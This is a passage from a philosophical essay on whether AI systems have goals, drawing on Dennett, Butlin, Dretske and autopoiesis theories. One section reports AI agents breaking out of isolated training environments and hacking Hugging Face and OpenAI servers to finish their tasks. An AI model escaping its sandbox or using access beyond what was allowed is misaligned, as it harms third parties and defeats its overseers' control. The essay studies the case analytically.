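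This part of the argument is weaker. If people's behaviour really does come from goals and a planner, an explanation in those terms can be long and still be the shortest one available. Physicists also face useless explanations, such as a law of nature that lists everything that happens, and few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. But simplicity still doesn't rule out the reversed goal, which is about as simple as the original however long both are.

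A better reply is to add an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope to find a small set that would be enough to infer what people want from their behaviour. Dennett's stance already includes one, because it treats the system as rational. With that assumption, we can conclude that the mouse wants the cheese. The assumption is reasonable for mice because mice that reliably avoided food would not have survived long, but that justification comes from the history of mice, not from watching this mouse.

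Dennett could also reply that if two readings predict the same behaviour in every situation, there is nothing more to know, so the difference between them doesn't matter. But they can predict different behaviour once the system itself changes. Suppose someone gives the mouse a better sense of smell. It should now get the cheese more often if it wanted it, and less often if it was trying to avoid it. Developers often make this kind of change to AI systems, so it matters whether a model's bad results come from a lack of ability or from its goals. Comparing versions provides evidence beyond the fixed behaviour in the proof, but we still have to assume that the goal stayed the same.

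Researchers might also look inside the system with probes and similar tools, but *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that such findings are too fragile without behavioural evidence.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, these questions became a subject of public debate. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing in isolated environments got access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share their work, and into some of OpenAI's own servers. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) writes that around 1,200 agents were involved and that they acted solely to complete their assigned tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as instructed.

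The agents also exchanged messages, which read like a conversation between people because language models produce ordinary English. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that this is why the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the groups of agents a "civilization". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects the reactions. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wanted people to stop using words like "suicide" for an agent shutting down. Her colleague Henry Shevlin warned of the opposite mistake, that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. Hurley found that a person's employer didn't predict which side they took.

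Dennett's test supports some of these words more than others. "The agents were trying to complete their tasks" predicts that an agent whose first approach fails will look for another, and the agents did so. "Self-sacrifice" would need to predict something that a plainer description does not, for instance that an agent will give up its own task to help others even when no message asks it to. If agents stop only when a message tells them to, "it follows messages" is simpler and predicts their behaviour just as well. Words such as "giddy", which also appeared in Patel's account, describe a feeling, and predicting behaviour correctly can't show that the feeling was there.

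The mathematician Timothy Gowers defines wants without reference to feelings. As Cheung reports in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Gowers counts as a want any "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that a system has because of its training. He puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". Fernández-Macías says the same agents had no goals of their own, because he thinks real agency means originating one's own ends. Both can be right, because Gowers asks whether the behaviour fits an aim and Fernández-Macías asks where the aim came from.

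*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a split between people who credit language models with human-like capacities and people who see only shallow pattern matching, and traces it to deep, long-standing disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends a limited use of goal-talk. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similarly limited case. It defends attributing undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to chatbots, but is more cautious about consciousness.

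Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, is more interested in who gains from such talk. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do and doesn't want to ban the practice, but he objects to the view that this is the *only* explanation worth having, which he says dominates in the AI industry. A company that describes its product as an independent actor draws attention away from its own decisions about design and testing. He thinks the design stance shows where the "trying" came from. But he rejects a strict design stance, since designers don't control every output and a program that runs code acts on the world whether or not it has intentions.

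Salvaggio and a moderate defender of the intentional stance, then, have little to disagree about when the stance is used as a tool for prediction. His worry about blame is reasonable, but describing the agents as having goals doesn't have to shift blame away from OpenAI. On his blog, Goedecke compares the agents to overenthusiastic interns. If OpenAI's interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could hold OpenAI responsible without denying that interns have goals.

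It is harder to say which goal the agents had. Fernández-Macías calls their behaviour obedience because they broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. But the environments were deliberately isolated, and a fully obedient agent would have stayed inside. The agents may have been trying to do what OpenAI wanted and misjudged what it allowed, or they may have been directed only at completing the task and treated the limits as obstacles. The break-ins fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary observer sees what an agent would do in every situation, but nobody has seen that for these agents, so further tests could help. An agent that had misjudged the limits should stop when someone states them clearly, while an agent directed only at the task should keep looking for a way around them.

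## Goals as the result of selection and learning

When a system's behaviour fits two goals equally well, its history might favour one of them. Biologists reason this way about organs. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its *function*. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants with similar hearts, and the noise didn't contribute to this.

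This became the *selected-effects* theory of function, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Justin Garson developed in different ways. It has the advantage of explaining malfunction. A stopped heart pumps nothing, but pumping is still its function, because selection kept past hearts for pumping. It is harder to explain what the stopped heart is failing to do if function depends only on what a part does now. An awkward result of the selected-effects theory is that a useful new trait produced by a mutation has no function in the first animal that has it.

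### The leaking hose

Wright's version is too broad, as Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) recalls Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, yet nobody would say that it is *for* poisoning them.

Philosophers have narrowed the theory in several ways. Millikan required a history of copying. A heart descends from earlier hearts that pumped, but the leak wasn't copied from anything. Neander tied biological functions to natural selection, which never acted on the leak. Garson allows functions wherever the members of a population compete to persist or reproduce. On his account, a connection between two brain cells can acquire a function if its effects lead the brain to keep it and prune competing connections. Nicholas Shea gave up on a single general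 condition and instead listed the processes that can give something a function, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

These repairs all exclude the leak, but they have different implications for AI. The weights in a neural network have no offspring, so a strict copying requirement would prevent training from giving them functions. Shea's list, by contrast, includes learning. Butlin gives reasons for including it, so the list need not be just a way of dodging counterexamples one at a time. Like natural selection, and unlike the leak, learning can build up complicated adaptations gradually and makes systems reliable at bringing about a result. The ability to learn also has a function of its own, since in all real cases it comes from natural selection or from a designer.

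### Dretske's bird

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske used learning to explain how a thought can govern an action. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view, and after the bird has eaten a few, that state starts to trigger pecking.

Dretske set three conditions for calling the result an action. An inner state must correlate with something in the surroundings, the system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly *because* of the correlation. If the bird's inner state had been just as common when no pellets were there, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird would not have learned to peck when in that state. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets and causes the pecking because of what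 it represents.

A thermostat fails this test because its maker connected the sensor to the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails, because evolution made the connection. Dennett asked why it should matter how the connection came about. Butlin admits that there is more to say, but he agrees with Dretske that it does matter, partly because an agent should have some independence from what its designer knew. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, since intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Trained neural networks do not fit that argument well, because they are both artificial and products of learning.

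### Why an image classifier has no goal

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its training makes the correct label for each picture more probable, much as pretraining does with the next token. After training on enough pictures of pandas, the network has some pattern of activity that correlates with pandas, and the pattern triggers the answer "panda" because of that correlation. This meets all three conditions, but AlexNet, like a heart, has a function without having any goals.

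AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct answer for each input. Its answers did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. A move in a game may score nothing but be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible. To play well, a system has to learn to make such moves.

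DQN, a system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games, learned from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used a method called Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the system has an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *a′* is the action that looks best there. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The error is what the action now seems to be worth minus the old estimate.

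Suppose a program starts in a room with a button and a door. Pressing the button gives a reward of 3 and ends the game. Going through the door gives nothing, but in the next room a second button gives 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so the program corrects each estimate by the whole error.

| Game | Action | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
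| 1 | Press the first button | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Go through the door | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Press the second button | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Go through the door | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |

From the fourth game on, the program values the door at 9 and the button at 3, so it prefers the door, even though going through it has never itself brought a reward. (In games 2 and 3 the door still had the lower value, so the program must sometimes try actions other than the one it values most.) The program would prefer the button if *γ* were below 0.3. With *γ* at 0.9, it would prefer the button only if the reward of 10 were at least thirteen steps away.

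Butlin says that a system like this produces its outputs because of what they make possible later. He calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and proposes that a system has goals if and only if learning with this sensitivity shaped its outputs. A goal belongs to the whole system, because the whole system acts, is affected by the consequences and acts again, whereas a function can belong to a part, such as AlexNet's panda pattern. Butlin doesn't intend his proposal to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, and it doesn't distinguish deliberate actions from habits.

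Butlin thinks a system can be an agent without representing the consequences of its actions. In a method called Monte Carlo control, a program plays whole games, records how much reward followed each action, and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest average reward. Butlin counts this program as an agent, although it has no model of where an action leads. He excludes a program that finds the best route using a map its programmer supplied, because it learned nothing. He also excludes most programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change what they face next.

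The slot-machine verdict seems unconvincing. If someone bricks up the door in the example, a program using the same method will learn to press the first button for its 3. It is hard to see why this program would lack a goal if the other one has one. Butlin could answer that the program's method would have exploited any later consequences, but that makes the goal depend on what the method could have done, while his account was about what actually shaped the outputs.

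### Language models after reinforcement learning

In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict text don't have goals. In pretraining, the next token comes from text a person has already written, so the model's prediction has no effect on what it sees next. A model could in principle make its later predictions easier by steering toward repetitive text, such as a long row of the same word, but pretraining gives it no chance to learn this. The post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that such models don't learn to act in ways that make their predictions correct. When people use the finished model, its outputs become part of its input, which makes it look more like an agent. On Butlin's account, this doesn't give the model goals, because training never took such effects into account.

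Reinforcement learning on long tasks does take them into account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents in which a language model supplies the policy and uses feedback from the environment to choose actions. Suppose again that a network makes eight attempts at a programming task and passes the tests in three, and that these three are among four attempts that began by reading the error log. The differences from the average reward add up to 3 × 0.625 − 0.375 = 1.5 for those four attempts and to −1.5 for the others. Training therefore makes reading the log more likely because it helped the agent find an edit that passed the tests, even though reading the log doesn't pass any tests by itself. This works much like Monte Carlo control, since it scores whole attempts instead of passing credit back one step at a time. It seems to satisfy Butlin's criterion.

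Chatbots trained on people's preferences between single answers are harder to classify. Each token affects the ones that follow it, so the training can be treated as a series of choices. But if the whole answer counts as one action, the training is more like a single choice, such as which slot machine to play.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, summarizes Butlin's view in a later paper, "The agency in language agents". He accepted that preference training makes chatbots sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, but noted that it works prompt by prompt and not over whole conversations. He also softened his view of models without such training, calling them borderline because they may learn systematically from the text they are given. A system meets his revised criterion if it responds to information about its goals by changing itself in ways that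 make it more likely to reach them over many steps. An agent with fixed weights could do this by keeping notes. Butlin was most confident about Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results, though he doubted that the goals of existing language agents were desires.

Butlin's later work shows the same mixture of confidence and caution. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which he co-wrote, allows that even simple programs that play tic-tac-toe learn and pursue goals in a broad sense. But it focuses on a stronger kind of agency, which involves states such as beliefs and desires, and doesn't claim that language agents have it. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes an indicator of agency that he proposed with others, which gives extra weight to responding flexibly when goals compete. DQN would do poorly on this indicator because it has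 only one score to raise in each game. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, likewise thinks that unity of purpose makes a system more of an agent. The abstract of Butlin's forthcoming chapter "Desire in AI", listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, says that many AI systems "arguably pursue goals, such as winning games or helping users".

It isn't clear how much of a language model's behaviour reinforcement learning explains. A model may read error logs, for example, mainly because it learned from the writing of programmers who did. Butlin argues that systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of what they do, so two models could behave alike but be agents to different degrees. In a talk about feelings, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he suggested that the evaluative states researchers have found in language models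 come more from modelling a persona, the character whose words the model produces, than from reinforcement learning.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* criticizes the field for calling every network trained by reinforcement learning an agent, because the label assumes without argument that these networks are agents. It recommends the neutral word "policy". Butlin does argue that they are agents, but he means that their outputs have a certain kind of history, while the post is about which training methods produce systems that could be dangerous. Someone could accept Butlin's account and still not know how a trained network will behave in a new situation.

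A system's history of selection or training does not always identify its goal. If passing the tests and having working software always went together in training, the same rewards fit either goal. Philosophers have had a similar argument about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves past. Selection kept the snapping because it caught flies, but those flies were also small dark things moving past, so the history fits either description of the frog's goal.

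### Swampman and the identical networks

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends, but he has never learned anything and has no ancestors. This raises the question of whether he wanted to get home. Butlin accepts that his own view implies Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and he thinks this is correct.

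Neural networks provide a more realistic version of the puzzle. Suppose reinforcement learning produces a network, Ada, that finds its way out of mazes, and someone copies its weights to another computer. It would be strange to say that the copy has no goal, because nearly everyone who uses an AI model uses a copy. Someone who holds the selection account doesn't have to say this. The copy has its weights because learning kept them when they got Ada out of mazes, much as a newborn's heart has a function because of what earlier hearts did.

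Copying behaviour is a harder case. Someone could record what Ada does at every point in every maze and use supervised learning to train a second network, Bob, to make the same moves. Butlin denies that such a mimic is an agent, because its training took no account of where a move led. But Bob could, by chance, end up with exactly the same weights as Ada.

There is some reason to attribute a goal only to Ada. Ada turns left at a certain fork because turning left led to the exit, whereas Bob turns left because Ada did. Their training histories also set different standards of success. If someone moves the exit and both networks walk into a wall, Ada has failed at what it was trained to do, but Bob has succeeded because it was trained only to match Ada.

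But the explanation for Bob's turn can go back one step further. Ada turned left because that led to the exit, so the exit helps to explain Bob's turn too. The copied file also got its weights secondhand. If a goal can pass from one computer to another in a file, anyone who claims that it can't pass through a set of recorded answers needs an argument for that.

A stronger objection is that Ada and Bob have the same present state, so they respond in the same way to every input and to every change anyone could make inside them. A want is a state that moves a system to act now, and the past can affect what a network does only through its present state. Anyone deciding whether it is safe to let the two networks control a robot would have no reason to treat them differently.

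Butlin replies to this kind of view that it has trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output. This objection isn't decisive, because the networks differ in how they work now. DQN estimates future reward, and its actions change the next screen it receives, whereas AlexNet outputs labels that don't affect its next input. We seem to need history to say that a stopped heart is malfunctioning, and perhaps to say that Ada has failed and Bob hasn't. It is much less obvious that we need it to explain what drives either network's behavior.

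On Butlin's view, a game-playing system remains an agent after its engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still result from what it learned before. This gives the view a practical advantage over defining an agent as anything that can still learn from consequences. Under that definition, the system would stop being an agent when its weights were frozen, even though it played exactly as before.

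### Whether gradient descent is selection

All of this assumes that training resembles selection closely enough to create functions and goals. Most networks train by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. For example, if a network has a single weight *w*, which starts at 1, and the penalty is (*w* − 3)², the slope at the start is −4. If each step is one tenth of the slope, *w* goes to 1.4, then to 1.72, and so on toward 3. An evolutionary method would instead make variants, say 0.6 and 1.4, and keep the one with the lower penalty. Gradient descent never tries 0.6 because it calculates from the slope that increasing *w* will reduce the penalty, so there is no competition between variants.

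On Garson's account, the lack of a population of rivals is a reason to doubt that gradient descent is selection. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection acts on populations and learning acts on one system, but he finds the same elements in both. Something has features that can persist or change, its surroundings supply inputs, its outputs have effects, and feedback from those effects determines which features persist. In the example, *w* settles at 3 because the penalty is lowest there, so it stays there because of what it does. If the evolutionary method also arrived at 3, it would be odd to say that its weight had a function but the weight found by gradient descent did not.

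Reinforcement learning looks more like selection than supervised learning does. The network produces different attempts, and training strengthens some at the expense of others, although it does so by calculating how to change the weights.

Both natural selection and training also preserve features that did nothing useful, such as the thumping sound of the heart. If the software agent happened to write a cheerful remark in each of its three successful attempts, training would make cheerful remarks more likely, along with reading the log. This effect should average out over many tasks, unless the remarks keep occurring with something that does help. Researchers could delete the remarks and see whether the agent passes fewer tests. That would show whether the remarks help now, but on the selection account their function depends on what they did during training.

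## Whether only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Swampman, the accidental copy of Donald Davidson, has no history of selection or learning, but he will still die if he doesn't eat, because his cells will run out of fuel. Some philosophers and biologists think this is enough to give him goals. On their view, a system has purposes of its own if it must keep rebuilding itself to exist, however it first came about. Organisms constantly rebuild themselves, but current AI systems don't.

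### From Kant's tree to the cell

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called organisms *natural purposes*, by which he meant that an organism is in a way both the cause and the effect of itself. A tree turns water and air into more of itself, and its leaves feed the branches that grew them. In a watch, one part moves another but doesn't make it, and a broken watch doesn't repair itself. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) describes how this comparison with artefacts, whose purposes come from outside, has long framed the debate. Kant thought people can't make sense of organisms without treating them as purposeful, but he didn't conclude that nature really contains purposes.

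In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same circularity in terms of chemistry. They used the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes, including a boundary around them. Reactions inside a cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic because it makes cars rather than the parts of the factory itself.

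Maturana and Varela at first denied that living things have purposes, and attributed any appearance of purpose to the observer. Varela later changed his mind. In "Life after Kant" (2002), he and Andreas Weber argued that a being that produces itself has a real concern with continuing to exist. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank applies Varela's ideas to AI. He recalls that Varela contrasted a logic of autonomy with the "logic of control" used by engineers, who study a thing from outside to learn what its parts are and how they interact. Frank holds that an autonomous agent makes its own goals and maintains itself, and that all living things are autonomous agents.

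Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009) used self-maintenance to define function. On their *organisational account*, a part has a function, roughly, if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood to the whole body, including its own muscle, and the body keeps the heart alive. Making a thumping noise isn't a function of the heart, because the noise doesn't help to maintain the body. The account agrees with the selected-effects theory about hearts, but it doesn't depend on ancestors, so Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat. The account has more trouble with a stopped heart, which no longer maintains anything.

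### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It is too short to measure a useful difference in sugar concentration between its two ends, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs toward the sugar last longer than its runs away from it. Over many runs, it moves toward the sugar.

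The self-maintenance view goes further than an account of goals as steering, because it also explains why the sugar is *good for* the bacterium. The cell's proteins and membrane keep breaking down, and replacing them takes energy and raw material. Sugar supplies both. If the cell goes without food for long enough, the repairs stop and it eventually falls apart. Sugar therefore affects whether the bacterium continues to exist, and it would do so even if nobody had ever heard of bacteria. Swimming is part of the same loop, because the cell uses sugar to build and power the motors that take it to more sugar. Supporters of the view conclude that reaching the sugar is the bacterium's own goal.

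On this view, a system can also make mistakes. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. The cell swims just as it would toward food but gains little or nothing, so we can call this a mistake without knowing anything about the cell's ancestors.

It is doubtful that sugar is good for a bacterium just because it keeps the bacterium going. Melted wax keeps a candle flame going, and the flame's heat melts more wax, but hardly anyone would say that wax is good for the flame. In 2005, the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo raised the related problem that self-production alone can't make one living state better than another, because a cell either produces itself or it doesn't. He argued that the system must also detect when it is drifting toward its limits and act to move away from them, which bacteria do and flames don't.

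This seems a good repair, but a thermostat already uses feedback to detect and correct drift. Self-maintenance then explains only why the bacterium's target is not arbitrary, whereas someone can set a thermostat to any temperature without making it better or worse off.

### Whether AI systems have anything at stake

Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, argues that language models lack feelings and genuine desires because they lack autopoiesis, or self-maintenance. An organism must find food, repair damage and counter threats or it dies, so some states are good for it and others bad. He thinks feelings in animals signal how well this work is going. A language model does no such work, and it computes only when someone sends a prompt. He compares it to a hammer lying on a table. He would judge whether an AI system has goals of its own by asking whether it is trying to maintain itself.

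An AI system's idleness between prompts is probably the least important part of this. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years and still be alive, while an AI agent can work for 30 hours without a break and do nothing to maintain the computers it runs on. The agent differs from the spore because people build and repair everything it depends on.

Heylighen also concludes that the problem of aligning present-day AI is much less severe than many people assume. That doesn't follow, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing at stake in his sense. If he is right about self-maintenance, such agents lack a wish to survive for its own sake, but they can still do damage in pursuit of a task.

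The philosopher Tom Cochrane reaches a similar view with a different argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). Thoughts and perceptions are about something, and he regards picking out what they are about as something a mind does to achieve a goal. Whether AI agents have minds therefore depends on whether they have goals of their own. He grants that they come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but argues that these make no sense without the aims of the people who program and instruct the agents, just as a footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender makes no sense without the larger goal of scoring. Living things can generate their own goals, he says, because their mental activity grows out of the work of keeping their bodies alive.

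The football example shows that sub-goals depend on a further goal, but not that the further goal has to belong to someone else. If the person who asked an agent to repair some software died a minute later, the agent would keep editing files until the tests passed. Cochrane would answer that the agent doesn't care about the tests, since caring comes from being alive. His case therefore depends on that claim about life, and the football example adds little to it.

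According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), an oak grows and feeds itself by its own nature, whereas a bed has a function because people made it and use it. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but people impose the ends of maximising reward and serving users on the machine, as they impose a function on the bed.

Sheepdogs are a problem for the view that an imposed goal can't also be one's own. Farmers bred them to herd for the farmers' reasons, yet a young collie rounding up ducks in a yard plainly wants to. A defender of the view could reply that the collie's ancestors already wanted to chase prey and breeders only redirected this, whereas a neural network has no wants before its training. The claim would then be that outsiders can reshape wants but can't create them in something that has no stake in anything. This is a better claim, but it needs a separate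 argument, because calling a goal "imposed" doesn't show that the claim is true.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) similarly compares current AI systems to people whose upbringing was oppressive, because training imposes the systems' "values" and the systems can't critically revise them. But people with such an upbringing still want things, so the comparison is better support for the claim that AI systems lack full autonomy, which requires reflecting on one's own values, than for the claim that they lack goals.

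Formosa and colleagues also deny that AI systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium. They argue that a bacterium keeps adjusting itself to its surroundings in order to survive, while machine learning systems work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". But rigidity doesn't seem to distinguish the two, since evolution fixed how *E. coli* responds to sugar, and a software agent adapts to far more kinds of obstacle than a bacterium does. The bacterium differs in that its adjustments keep it alive.

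*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) distinguishes several things a language model lacks. The model is not the product of its own activity, it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it is only partly the source of its exchanges with the world, because a user usually starts them. The last of these is changing as people give agents longer tasks and let them start work on a schedule, but the first two would still be true of an agent that ran for a year.

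One could object that networks grow through training, and that data centres have a kind of metabolism because they consume energy. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) replies that training only changes numbers on unchanged hardware, whereas an embryo physically builds itself, including its own boundary. It adds that the hardware has no interest in whether the algorithm survives. That is a real difference, but the paper's further argument against AI, that training minimises an "extrinsic" penalty, is less convincing, because natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants whether or not they cared about having any.

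The biologist William Haseltine disagrees with all of these writers about the premise, and holds in *A New Form Of Life* (2026) that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. Definitions of life that emphasise copying and evolution may allow this, but Maturana and Varela's does not, since a language model doesn't produce the hardware it runs on.

People who accept that AI systems are not alive may still have the impression that these systems want things. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes that human brains learned to treat fluent replies as a sign of an agent because, until recently, only living, vulnerable bodies could hold a fluent conversation. Her hypothesis predicts that brains will keep doing this whatever the person believes about the system. If so, the impression is weak evidence that a chatbot wants anything, though it would be mistaken only if wanting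 requires a living body.

### Shea on imposed purposes

Nicholas Shea's "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", published in *Mind & Language* in 2026, grants AI more than Cochrane does. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, his summary of the paper, Shea (2026) says that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but of fundamentally different kinds. AI agents currently act for purposes that come from outside, while organisms act for purposes of their own.

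Shea says purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that this doesn't happen in current AI systems, even when they pursue goals that nobody intended. The bacterium illustrates this, because its swimming brings in the sugar that keeps it alive. Passing the tests doesn't sustain the software agent in this way, since it runs for as long as someone pays for the computers. Shea's point about unintended goals also applies to the Hugging Face break-ins, because an agent doesn't gain a purpose of its own by departing from its developers' wishes.

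He anticipates the complaint that this is prejudice in favour of biology. He says the source of an agent's own purposes is not "organocentric", so AI systems could come to have it, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. Heylighen's argument leaves similar room, since autopoiesis is defined by a system's organisation, without reference to carbon or cells. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, by contrast, supports restricting subjecthood to living systems.

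If AI can be built with or without purposes of its own, developers can choose which kind to build. Shea would like them to build increasingly powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes. It might be hard to notice if a developer chose otherwise. Suppose a company let an agent earn the money for its own servers, and shut it down when the money ran out. The agent's successes would then keep it running, much as sugar keeps the bacterium running, although people would still make the servers. The company could set this up without intending to give the agent a purpose of its own.

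### Hunger strikes, ants and life support

People often pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and sometimes goals that threaten it. A hunger striker, for example, wants something badly enough to stop eating. A supporter of the self-maintenance view can reply that the striker can have purposes only because she is a living thing, even though this purpose works against her life. That is plausible, but anyone who says it accepts that a goal can be a person's own without helping to maintain her, so something else must make that particular goal hers.

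Barandiaran and Rama offer a broader version of the view in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They ground goals in the maintenance of an organism's whole organisation, which includes its ways of perceiving and acting as well as its body. Goals are temporary states toward which the organism's activity tends, nested as means and ends. The broader version helps with cases like smoking, where each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next, so the habit maintains itself while damaging the smoker's lungs.

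On this broader view, some software may also have goals of its own. An agent could keep notes about a project, read them at the start of each session, and update them so that the next session can continue the work. The pattern would persist because of what the agent did, without any metabolism. Anyone who wants to exclude such an agent has to argue that the self-maintaining pattern must belong to a living body, and explain why the body matters if the pattern is what gives the smoker her goal.

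In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, a few workers stay outside at sunset to seal the nest entrance with sand, and most of them die before morning. This is another difficulty for the view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, because the sealing does nothing to maintain those workers. One could attribute the goal to the colony, as the self-maintaining system, but the individual worker carries the sand and finds another way when something blocks her path. A selection account handles this case more easily, because colonies whose workers sealed the nest left more descendants.

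The same difficulty arises inside a single body. A well-known film shows a white blood cell pursuing a bacterium as if hunting it. Templeton Foundation (2023) asks why people who recognise purpose in their own behaviour should rule it out for simpler organisms. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell goes further, telling Quanta Magazine (2026) that he thinks all living organisms can act as causes. He understands agency as acting for reasons of one's own. But the white blood cell is hunting on behalf of the body and may soon die, so it isn't obvious whether the reasons are the cell's or the body's.

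The most damaging objection, I would expect many readers to feel, is also the simplest:

 self-maintenance may explain why goals arose without being part of what a goal is. Animals had to eat to stay alive, and this is surely why they feel hunger. But the need to stay alive may be no more a part of wanting than a jug's history is a part of holding water. Consider a patient on a ventilator, with a feeding tube and a dialysis machine. Other people now do much of the work of keeping her alive, and she doesn't want to see her daughter any less for it. Her cells still maintain themselves, of course. Imagine, then, that machines took over their repairs too, molecule by molecule, while her brain went on working exactly as before. It is hard to believe that her wants would fade as the machines took over.

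A defender might say that her brain activity would still sustain itself, with each thought leading to others. Heylighen makes a similar claim about consciousness, which he describes as activity that is lost unless the brain keeps it circulating. But this reply changes the requirement from rebuilding a body to sustaining a pattern of activity, and it is much less clear that no computer could do that.

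### Svensson's case against natural purpose

The argument about AI assumes that organisms have purposes of their own. The evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson rejects this way of talking about organisms. *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology* (Svensson, 2026) traces the two ideas to Aristotle and to Kant and the German romantics. Svensson associates them with discredited theories such as vitalism, which held that a special force drives living things, and orthogenesis, which held that an inner direction drives evolution. He argues that what people perceive as agency and natural purpose are only historical products of natural selection. He accepts that the words can be useful metaphors and can guide research, but he thinks they add little to our understanding of evolution and encourage biologists to see adaptations everywhere.

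Svensson also notes that large grants from the John Templeton Foundation have supported the revival of these ideas. The foundation also funds Frank's project. This funding may help explain why so much work on the subject is appearing, but neither the funding nor an idea's past associations show that the idea is false.

Svensson's claim about natural selection matters more. If selection fully explains why bacteria swim toward sugar, then adding that sugar is good for them may explain nothing further. Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes weakens this conclusion. Natural selection is the ultimate cause of the swimming, but the bacterium depends on sugar now, however that dependence arose. Svensson's objection to reading purposes into evolution itself is stronger, but the argument from self-maintenance doesn't require doing that.

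If he were right about organisms as well, living things wouldn't have natural purposes, so nobody could say that AI systems differ from them by lacking such purposes. A bacterium and a software agent would still differ in how they work and how they came about, but people would have to decide on other grounds whether either one wants anything.

### Machines with a body to regulate

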